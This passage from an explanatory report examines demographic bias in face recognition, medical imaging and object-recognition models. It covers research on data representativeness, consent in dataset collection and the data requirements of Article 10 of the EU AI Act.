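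Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates for Chinese faces, including one that the company CloudWalk submitted for testing in December 2020, so high rates for East Asians are avoidable. The developers probably trained on more Chinese faces, though the test results alone cannot confirm this.

Missed matches depend more on the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height will photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better lighting or a movable camera would address these problems more directly than a larger training set, which cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

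Very poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that two different people may get a high similarity score when one of the faces is only 32 by 24 pixels. This matters for police work, where the picture of a suspect often comes from a security camera.

### From a match to an arrest

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face-recognition search linked a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. As The New York Times reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), detectives then showed a line-up that included his photograph to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had seen only the video and not the theft itself. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped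 the case.

This arrest fits the pattern in NIST's data, but we cannot tell from a single case whether the higher false-match rate for Black faces caused it. The image was poor, and the police treated the search result as stronger evidence than it was. The line-up added little evidence because the contractor only compared photographs with the same video. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on face-recognition results alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from such a search.

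Investigators often set a search to return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the offender isn't in the database, the search returns only innocent people, and the reviewer has to reject them all. Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Grother warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces and that software is far better at it, especially when the reviewer is tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group.

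British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. If the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match in more than 99% of searches. But it was more likely to return the wrong people for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

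At a lower match threshold, face recognition searches produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was particularly high for Black women. A search that almost always finds the right person can still be about a hundred times more likely to return a wrong one for some groups than for others.

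Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces knew the system was biased and successfully lobbied to use it, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that it has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups.

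### When "Indian" is a single group

NIST's results have a single row for India, and many face datasets have a single category for all Indians or South Asians. Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested in *IndicFairFace* whether such a category hides differences within the country. They collected photographs from all 28 states and 8 union territories, aiming for 100 men and 100 women from each. Where they had too few, they added altered copies of the photographs they had. They used half of this set to test CLIP and similar vision-language models.

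The researchers used each model to find the 500 faces that best matched phrases such as "Indian person". An even spread across India's 36 states and territories would have been about 14 faces from each. For several of the models, 45–50% of the faces came from just five: Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat. Nagaland, Mizoram and Sikkim, all in the north-east, contributed between one and three faces each, and some models returned none from them.

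In a second experiment, the models had to label faces from 11 of the neglected states and territories as "Indian candidate" or "foreign candidate".

| State | OpenAI CLIP, smaller version: labelled Indian (%) | SigLIP 2, one version: labelled Indian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assam | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Sikkim | 52.1 | 85.5 |
| Nagaland | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| Arunachal Pradesh | 22.0 | 84.7 |

A company that used this version of CLIP to sort job applicants would treat most people from Nagaland as foreigners, and could easily miss the error if it checked only a single accuracy figure for all Indians.

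Some of the difference may come from where the photographs were found. Most came from Wikimedia Commons, but for a few small states, including Mizoram, the researchers had to add results from Google searches for phrases like "Mizoram man face". The models also matched faces with words rather than with other faces, so the study does not show that false matches vary between Indian states, though it gives NIST and others a good reason to check whether they do.

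Mohsin and colleagues then altered the models' features to remove information about states, after which most of the models labelled nearly all the faces as Indian. This is weak evidence that the change fixed the problem, because all the faces in the experiment were Indian. A model that labelled every face as Indian, regardless of where the person was from, would have scored 100%.

### Skin cancer on darker skin

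In medicine, the closest equivalent to *Gender Shades* is a test of skin-cancer models. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from 570 patients at Stanford's clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin by age, sex and broad type of diagnosis, so that differences in these traits would not distort the comparison.

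They tested three models. One was trained on HAM10000, the set of lesion images from Austria and Australia that the Bogotá study also used. The table shows AUC, where random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Developers' own test (%) | Stanford, lightest skin (%) | Stanford, darkest skin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 93 | 64 | 55 |
| DeepDerm | 88 | 61 | 50 |
| HAM10000 model | 92 | 72 | 57 |

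The difference between skin tones was larger for missed cancers. ModelDerm caught 41% of cancers on the lightest skin and 12% on the darkest, while DeepDerm caught 69% and 23%. The third model caught few cancers in any group. The darkest-skinned group had only 48 malignant lesions, of which ModelDerm caught six, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

All three models also did much worse on light skin than in their developers' tests, so skin tone was not their only problem. Doctors had found every lesion in the Stanford set suspicious enough to biopsy, which makes the set harder to classify than a random collection of moles. The Stanford images are also ordinary clinical photographs, whereas HAM10000's were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument.

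The labels may be part of the cause. Dermatologists who judged the Stanford photographs by eye were also less accurate on darker skin. If a training set relies on such judgements instead of biopsies, its labels for dark skin will probably contain more mistakes, and collecting more photographs labelled the same way would repeat those mistakes.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

A model that clears patients without a doctor's review would do the most harm by missing disease. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this risk in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained networks on three large American collections totaling more than 700,000 X-rays and measured how often a network reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease.

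One collection, from a hospital in Boston, also recorded patients' race and insurance. On these X-rays, the network missed disease more often in women, in patients under 20, in Black and Hispanic patients, and in those on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. It often missed disease at an even higher rate in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. If a hospital used the network to decide whose X-rays doctors read first, these patients would be more likely to wait.

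In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (2022), Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker dispute what these results mean, partly because the test labels may be biased. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and the test X-rays came from the same collections as the training X-rays. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some group, the test labels would contain the same errors, and the measured gap could be too large or too small.

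They also point out that the networks used a single threshold for all patients. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, as in the earlier example, where the model separated sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups. Differences between groups in how common or severe disease is can produce this pattern. In a separate reply, Mukherjee and colleagues argued that the study should have accounted for other differences between the groups that could explain part of the gap.

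These objections seriously weaken the claim that the networks had learned less about Black or female patients. But if the labels are roughly right, a hospital that used such a network with one threshold for all patients would still miss more disease in some groups. The objections do affect the remedy. A shifted threshold needs recalibration, and wrong labels need to be corrected with better evidence, such as a CT scan or a fresh reading by several radiologists. More X-rays from the same archive would fix neither problem. The experiment by Ceccon and colleagues supports this, since wrong labels for women widened the gap far more than leaving women out of the training data did.

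### Failure at another hospital

A model can also perform worse overall at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). Its AUC was 93.1% on new X-rays from the same two places, but 81.5% on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

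Most of the network's apparent skill may have come from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray, without examining any of them, would have given an AUC of about 86%. The researchers found that a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. This is the same task as Torralba and Efros's dataset-guessing game, and recognising the hospital did not help the network diagnose pneumonia in the X-rays from Indiana.

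Zech's network was an experiment, but commercial products have failed in a similar way. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients' records. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Its AUC was 63%, compared with the 76–83% Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Both kinds of error affected patients there, because staff who receive many false alarms have less time and attention for the real ones.

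### Medical foundation models

Newer medical models learn from X-rays and the reports doctors wrote about them, much as CLIP learns from pictures and captions, so nobody has to label each disease by hand. This could have removed some of the older models' faults. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, one of the best known of these newer models, on five collections of chest X-rays from several countries.

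CheXzero had matched radiologists in average accuracy, but it missed disease in disadvantaged groups more often than radiologists did, and the gap was widest for people in two of these groups, such as Black women. This is some evidence against the explanation that some groups' X-rays are harder to read, since that should affect radiologists too. A badly placed threshold for reporting disease could still contribute to the gap. The model's features also revealed patients' age, sex and race more accurately than radiologists could judge them from the same X-rays. The model does not necessarily use race in a diagnosis, but it could if the training reports contain a pattern linking the two.

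### Patients missing from the records

Outsiders cannot check most medical products this way, because the makers publish too little about the patients. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, read the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and fewer than one in five reported their age. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 summaries and found that 95.5% gave no demographic information.

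A company may have tested its device on a varied group without publishing the details. A hospital cannot tell from a summary that omits those details whether the device works for its own patients, and can find out only by running its own test.

Evidence that the devices help patients is rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published papers for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few separate results for subgroups, and they frequently excluded vulnerable people.

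The search could have missed trials that were unregistered or listed under another name, but it would have to have missed a huge number to change the conclusion. The gap also extends beyond the United States. Lunde points out that FDA clearance often makes it possible to sell a device around the world, so a clinic in a poor country may buy one that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

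## Adding data for missing groups, and what the rules require

Adding photographs from a missing group helps a model most when it was trained on very few of them. It helps much less when errors on that group come from wrong labels, bad photographs or an unsuitable model, which more data would not fix. From December 2027, European law will require "sufficiently representative" data for some uses of AI, but it does not specify how representative the data must be.

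### How a group's error falls as its data grow

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with a simple formula. If a training set has n examples and m of them come from the group, then

error ≈ σ² / m^p + τ² / n^q + δ

The term with m shrinks as the group's own examples increase. The term with n shrinks as the whole dataset grows, because what a model learns from pictures of one group, such as edges and shapes, helps it with others. The last term, δ, does not shrink with more data of the same kind. The numbers σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how quickly they shrink.

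Suppose σ is 1 and p is ½, so that the term with m is 1/√m. For a group with 100 pictures, 300 more lower this term from 0.10 to 0.05, which removes 5 percentage points of error. For a group with 10,000 pictures, 300 more lower it from 0.0100 to 0.0099, which removes less than 0.02 percentage points. Even if the small group makes up only 5% of the population, giving it the pictures lowers the average error about 18 times as much as giving them to the large group.

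A developer who wants the best average score may therefore have good reason to collect data from a small group. Rolf and colleagues worked out the ideal mix for the lowest average error. If the groups differ only in their share s of the population, each group's share of the data should be proportional to

s^(1/(p + 1))

With p at ½, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data.

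Error usually falls more slowly than in this example. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found p close to ½ in only one, where the task was to tell whether the thing in a small picture moves by air or by land. In the others, p was between 0.02 and 0.21. It was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over in a collection of skin-lesion photographs. With that value, four times as many pictures from the group would remove only 24% of the term, and halving it would take 32 times as many. The researchers warn against taking these estimates literally, since quite different values of p can fit the same results.

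The researchers also changed each group's share of the training data while keeping the total fixed. For the skin lesions, the average error rose sharply when older patients supplied less than 20% of the pictures. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average error hardly changed, but the error for each group could change considerably. Within this range, a developer can often improve results for the worse-served group with almost no increase in the average error.

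Finding the best mix in advance is harder. Rolf and colleagues took 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used the formula to predict which mix would most help the worse-served genre. On average, the predicted mix did better than equal shares or the genres' natural shares. But a small pilot is a poor guide to the best mix for a much larger collection. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a set of 40,000.

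Adding data can even make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. The skin-lesion collection combines several studies. One of them, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 show harmless lesions. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUC from 89.0% to 90.5% on images from the other studies.

### Too few examples, missing information or a poor model

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into parts that need different remedies.

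| Part of the error | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Too few examples, so the model depends heavily on which ones it happened to get | More examples from the group |
| Noise | The recorded information does not determine the answer | New kinds of information |
| Bias | The model is too simple for the group, or otherwise unsuitable | A better model |

"Bias" is a statistical term here and does not mean prejudice.

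Chen and colleagues applied this to American census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 had cut this gap by 40%, so a shortage of examples explained much of it. But the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain even with unlimited data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the researchers expected that gap to stay at about 8 points however many people they added.

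Some of the missing information seemed to concern managers. Among managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. The census facts may explain male managers' pay better than female managers' pay. If so, a more detailed list of managerial jobs could help more than extra records.

In a second test, a model used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients, and a group's size did not determine its error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 70.8%. In a third test, on book reviews, predictions were worse for books by women, and Chen and colleagues estimated that adding reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the gap.

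Developers usually cannot measure all the parts of the error separately because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which nobody normally has. But a developer can train on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, and plot each group's error. If a group's error is still falling at the end, more examples will probably help. If it has levelled off, the developer should look for another cause, such as wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues did not study.

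Equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) removed the imbalance between income groups in Dollar Street and still found that some groups were harder for a model. The model had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which might explain why some groups were harder, but not why the model amplified the differences.

### Changing the share of women in X-ray data

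The most direct evidence of how a group's share of the training data affects a model comes from experiments that change only that share. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran one with chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions, using sets of 48,568 images, with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each condition. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

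Networks trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the less common sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal mix. Networks trained on the equal mix did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The researchers saw the same pattern with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays.

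This fits Rolf's formula. Increasing the number of images of one sex from about 12,000 to 24,000 helped, but increasing it from 24,000 to 48,000 made no clear difference, perhaps because the network learned almost as much from images of the other sex. The significance tests probably make the results look more certain than they are, since the 20 random selections came from the same patients and overlapped. A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter in a clinic.

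Women's X-rays make up 43.5% of the full collection, which is much closer to an equal mix than to the 25% that did harm. A shortage of them is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between the sexes in a network trained on that collection. This is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that, for chest X-rays, wrong labels did far more harm than leaving women out.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tries to explain why a group's share of the training data matters a great deal in some experiments and not at all in others. It proposes that developers can predict this from how easily the groups can be separated using a model's internal features, and reports that the prediction held across varied datasets and models. A developer could then check whether adding data is likely to help before paying for it. The paper also warns that people might misuse its findings to justify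 spending nothing on data from marginalised groups, and that estimates of separability from small samples can be wrong.

### Training on Dollar Street and GeoDE

For household objects, the largest reported gains come from training on Dollar Street. IEEE Spectrum reports that a ResNet fine-tuned on some Dollar Street pictures was right at least 70% of the time in every income group. Without this training, even the best network tested was right barely more than 20% of the time for the poorest quarter. The experiment by Richards and colleagues also raised accuracy greatly by retraining only a network's final layer.

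In both cases the test pictures came from Dollar Street too, so the networks had also learned the collection's labels and its photographers' habits. A strict test would put all the pictures from one home in either the training set or the test set, so that a network could not succeed by recognising a kitchen it had already seen. Dollar Street's pictures are also unevenly spread across countries. *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) counts 4,704 pictures from India, compared with a median of 407 per country.

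Ramaswamy and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their own collection, GeoDE. They started with 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the kinds of objects in GeoDE, then replaced 29,820 of them with the same number of GeoDE pictures from all six regions. With each set, they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen network that had learned from unlabeled Flickr photographs.

| Test | ImageNet only (%) | ImageNet and GeoDE (%) |
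|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, all regions | 66.9 | 87.8 |
| GeoDE, Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 |
| GeoDE, Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Dollar Street, 13 kinds of object | 60 | 69 |

The gain was 20.9 points on GeoDE's own test pictures and 9 points on Dollar Street. The Dollar Street gain better indicates how the model would do elsewhere, because none of the training pictures came from that collection. The 9-point figure seems to be weighted toward objects with more pictures, since a simple average over the 13 kinds of object rises by only 7 points, from 67% to 74%.

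The results also varied widely by object. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 49% to 65% for hand soap, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. GeoDE's narrow definition of a stove may partly explain the fall for stoves, since Dollar Street includes charcoal and wood stoves. The 9-point gain is an average over all incomes, so it does not show how much accuracy improved for images from the poorest homes.

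### How much comes from matching the test's style

A model can improve on GeoDE's African pictures by learning what African objects such as stoves look like, or by learning how GeoDE's contributors take photographs. We can roughly separate these effects by comparing Africa with Europe, since ImageNet already had many European pictures. Accuracy rose by 24.0 points on GeoDE's African pictures and by 20.1 on its European ones. If the European gain came entirely from matching GeoDE's style, only about 4 of Africa's 24 points would come from seeing more African objects. The true figure could be higher, because some of the European gain may also have come from seeing new objects, such as the worn, ordinary things in European homes that people seldom put on the web.

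Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a similar test, adding pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose in both that region and Europe, but more in that region. It was still rising when they ran out of pictures, so a larger collection might help further.

They also compared how useful pictures from each collection are for training. A model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures did as well on the rest of Dollar Street as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures. On GeoDE's test, a model trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures of the relevant objects did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. Both collections show ordinary objects from many countries, so much of a training picture's usefulness must come from having the same source as the test pictures.

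Gustafson and colleagues provide more evidence that style matters. Many networks contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, using averages estimated from the training pictures. When the researchers re-estimated these averages on Dollar Street for a network trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose, although its weights had not changed. The network had adjusted to the general look of the pictures without learning about any new objects.

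Matching the style of the test is still useful if the test resembles real use. If an app's users photograph objects at home with a phone, its model would benefit from training on such photographs. But developers who report a gain on a single collection should also test on another, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

### New photographs, reweighting and synthetic images

New photographs are expensive. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 each, the 29,820 photographs in its training experiment cost about $32,000, not counting the researchers' time. So developers often try to make better use of the pictures they already have.

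Reweighting makes each picture of an underrepresented group count for more in training. But if a dataset has only 100 pictures of a group, counting each one ten times adds no new pictures, and any wrong label also counts ten times.

Rolf and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on all five of their datasets. On the two image datasets, they also tested a method that trains the model to reduce error for whichever group has the highest error. On images, both methods helped most when one group was almost absent, but neither helped as much as a better mix of data. Weighting had little effect on predictions from student and income records, and made predictions worse for book reviews. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiment with celebrity photographs, weighting also reduced the gap between men and women less than changing the pictures did.

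Developers can also balance a dataset by discarding pictures from the larger group, as ImageNet's makers proposed for their categories of people. This requires no new pictures, but it shrinks the dataset. According to Rolf's formula, that raises the model's error for every group whose results the discarded pictures had improved.

An image generator can produce a thousand synthetic images of Nigerian kitchens in an afternoon, but it was trained on web pictures with the same gaps as the datasets. Stable Diffusion 3.5 put stone walls on 99% of the Egyptian houses it generated, and a model trained on those images would learn that Egyptian houses are made of stone. Generators are more promising for editing real photographs in ways they handle well, such as changing the lighting or angle. In both cases, only testing the trained model on real photographs can show whether the synthetic images helped.

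### Collecting faces with consent

Getting permission is a larger problem than price when collecting photographs of people. Sony's research arm, Sony AI, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 as an alternative to pictures taken from the web without permission. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, it has more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Sony AI told the participants about the project and its possible risks before they agreed to take part.

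FHIBE was slow and expensive to make. In *The FHIBE Team* (2025), Sony AI says the work took three years and was designed around consent and payment. Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025), a Japanese summary of the researchers' Nature article, also mentions the difficulty and cost.

Sony AI intended FHIBE for evaluating fairness and robustness (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*), not for replacing a web-scale training set, which it is much too small to do. It records details of the people, the cameras and the surroundings, such as the lighting, which should help a developer tell whether a model fails because of someone's skin tone or because the room is dark. But it averages only about 25 people per country, which is enough to compare broad groups but far too few for a reliable result in most single countries.

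### Does inclusion mean more surveillance?

People from a missing group may not want to be included. Although their own results favour collecting more data, Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can place "undue burdens of surveillance" on a group or bypass its members' consent. A company that needs more photos of dark-skinned people might take them from social media or police files. If its system works better as a result, the police can use it to track the same people more effectively.

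The families in Dollar Street received no money for their pictures, and the collection's licence lets companies use it commercially without charge. IEEE Spectrum reports that MLCommons, which hosts the collection, will handle requests from people who want their pictures removed. But removing a picture cannot undo training that has already happened, and researchers kept using old copies of ImageNet long after its makers had revised it.

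Developers can respond to this objection by asking permission and paying for images. Ramaswamy and colleagues bought the rights to GeoDE's pictures, with explicit permission to use them for machine learning. They asked for photographs of objects and told contributors to avoid showing people, and only 0.78% of the images contained anything that could identify someone. These steps answer most of the objection when the task is recognising objects such as stoves and toothbrushes.

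Another reply is that leaving a group out of the training data does not protect it. If the police search for a Black suspect with a system trained on few Black faces, an innocent person may face a higher risk of a false match. This is a good argument for testing such systems on every group they will be used on, which takes far fewer faces than training does. It is a weaker argument for collecting more training data, because it depends on the police using the system anyway. Consent does not settle whether to collect more data either, because the people who agree to appear in a dataset cannot agree on behalf of everyone whom a camera will later scan.

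### Defining and documenting what a dataset covers

Money spent on "diverse" data may be wasted if nobody has decided what kind of diversity the model needs. Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset makers define diversity, choose how to measure it, and check that the finished dataset has it. They work through these steps for Segment Anything, a large dataset for training models to outline objects.

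A developer collecting pictures of stoves might define diversity as variety in how households cook. The developer could measure it by the number of pictures for each fuel, such as gas, electricity, charcoal and wood, and have people who know the homes do a count as a check. A thousand pictures of gas stoves from 60 countries would then fail, though they would pass if diversity meant the number of countries.

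The definition matters because "diversity" may also refer to the people who labelled the pictures. Zhao and colleagues quote one dataset paper that describes its annotators as varied in gender, age, region and dialect. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) finds that papers often do not make clear which definition they use. It also cites work in which common measures of diversity fail in simple cases.

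Dataset makers can publish such decisions in a datasheet, a standard list of questions and answers that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The first questions in FHIBE's datasheet are why the dataset exists, what task it was for and what gap it was meant to fill. The datasheet also lists its authors and reviewers and the date of the last change.

Documentation lets a developer find out what is missing from a dataset before training a model, though it doesn't supply the missing pictures. Shankar and colleagues had to guess which countries ImageNet's pictures came from because nobody had recorded them. Recording each picture's country when it was collected would have taken almost no effort.

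### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for "high-risk" systems, which include remote face recognition and many medical devices. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, applies the same standard to labels in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

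Article 10's data requirements depend on the people a system is intended for. Developers must account for the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which they intend the system to be used. They must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying. Several datasets together can meet the standard even if none does alone.

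None of these duties applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, which became law in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the changes as the first formal amendments to the Act. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 10 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

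Comparing a model's accuracy across ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive. The same amendment adds Article 4a, which lets developers use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Country and household income are not on the list of sensitive data, so a test like Dollar Street's would not need this exception.

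Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative". It sets no minimum share or number of examples for any group, and no maximum gap in accuracy. It also does not specify whether the data should match the makeup of the population or cover every group well. Larrazabal and colleagues found that X-ray datasets with 25% women gave worse results for women, but it is unclear whether such a dataset would meet the requirement. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one reason for the delay.

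A flexible rule has some advantages, because no single share of data for each group would suit every task. The experiments by Chen and Rolf also give little support for a fixed quota, since the best mix differed between datasets and more data sometimes did not narrow the gap between groups. A limit on the gap in test results might be easier to justify than a rule about the mix of training data, but checking it would still require enough correctly labeled test cases from each group.

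It is also unclear how far Article 10 applies to pre-training data. A company might take a network that someone else trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on carefully balanced X-rays. The article refers to training data but does not specify whether ImageNet would count. The amended Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give developers the information they need, but it exempts most free, open-source components. A small network that anyone can download would probably be exempt, so the company might have no right to learn which pictures its model was first trained on.
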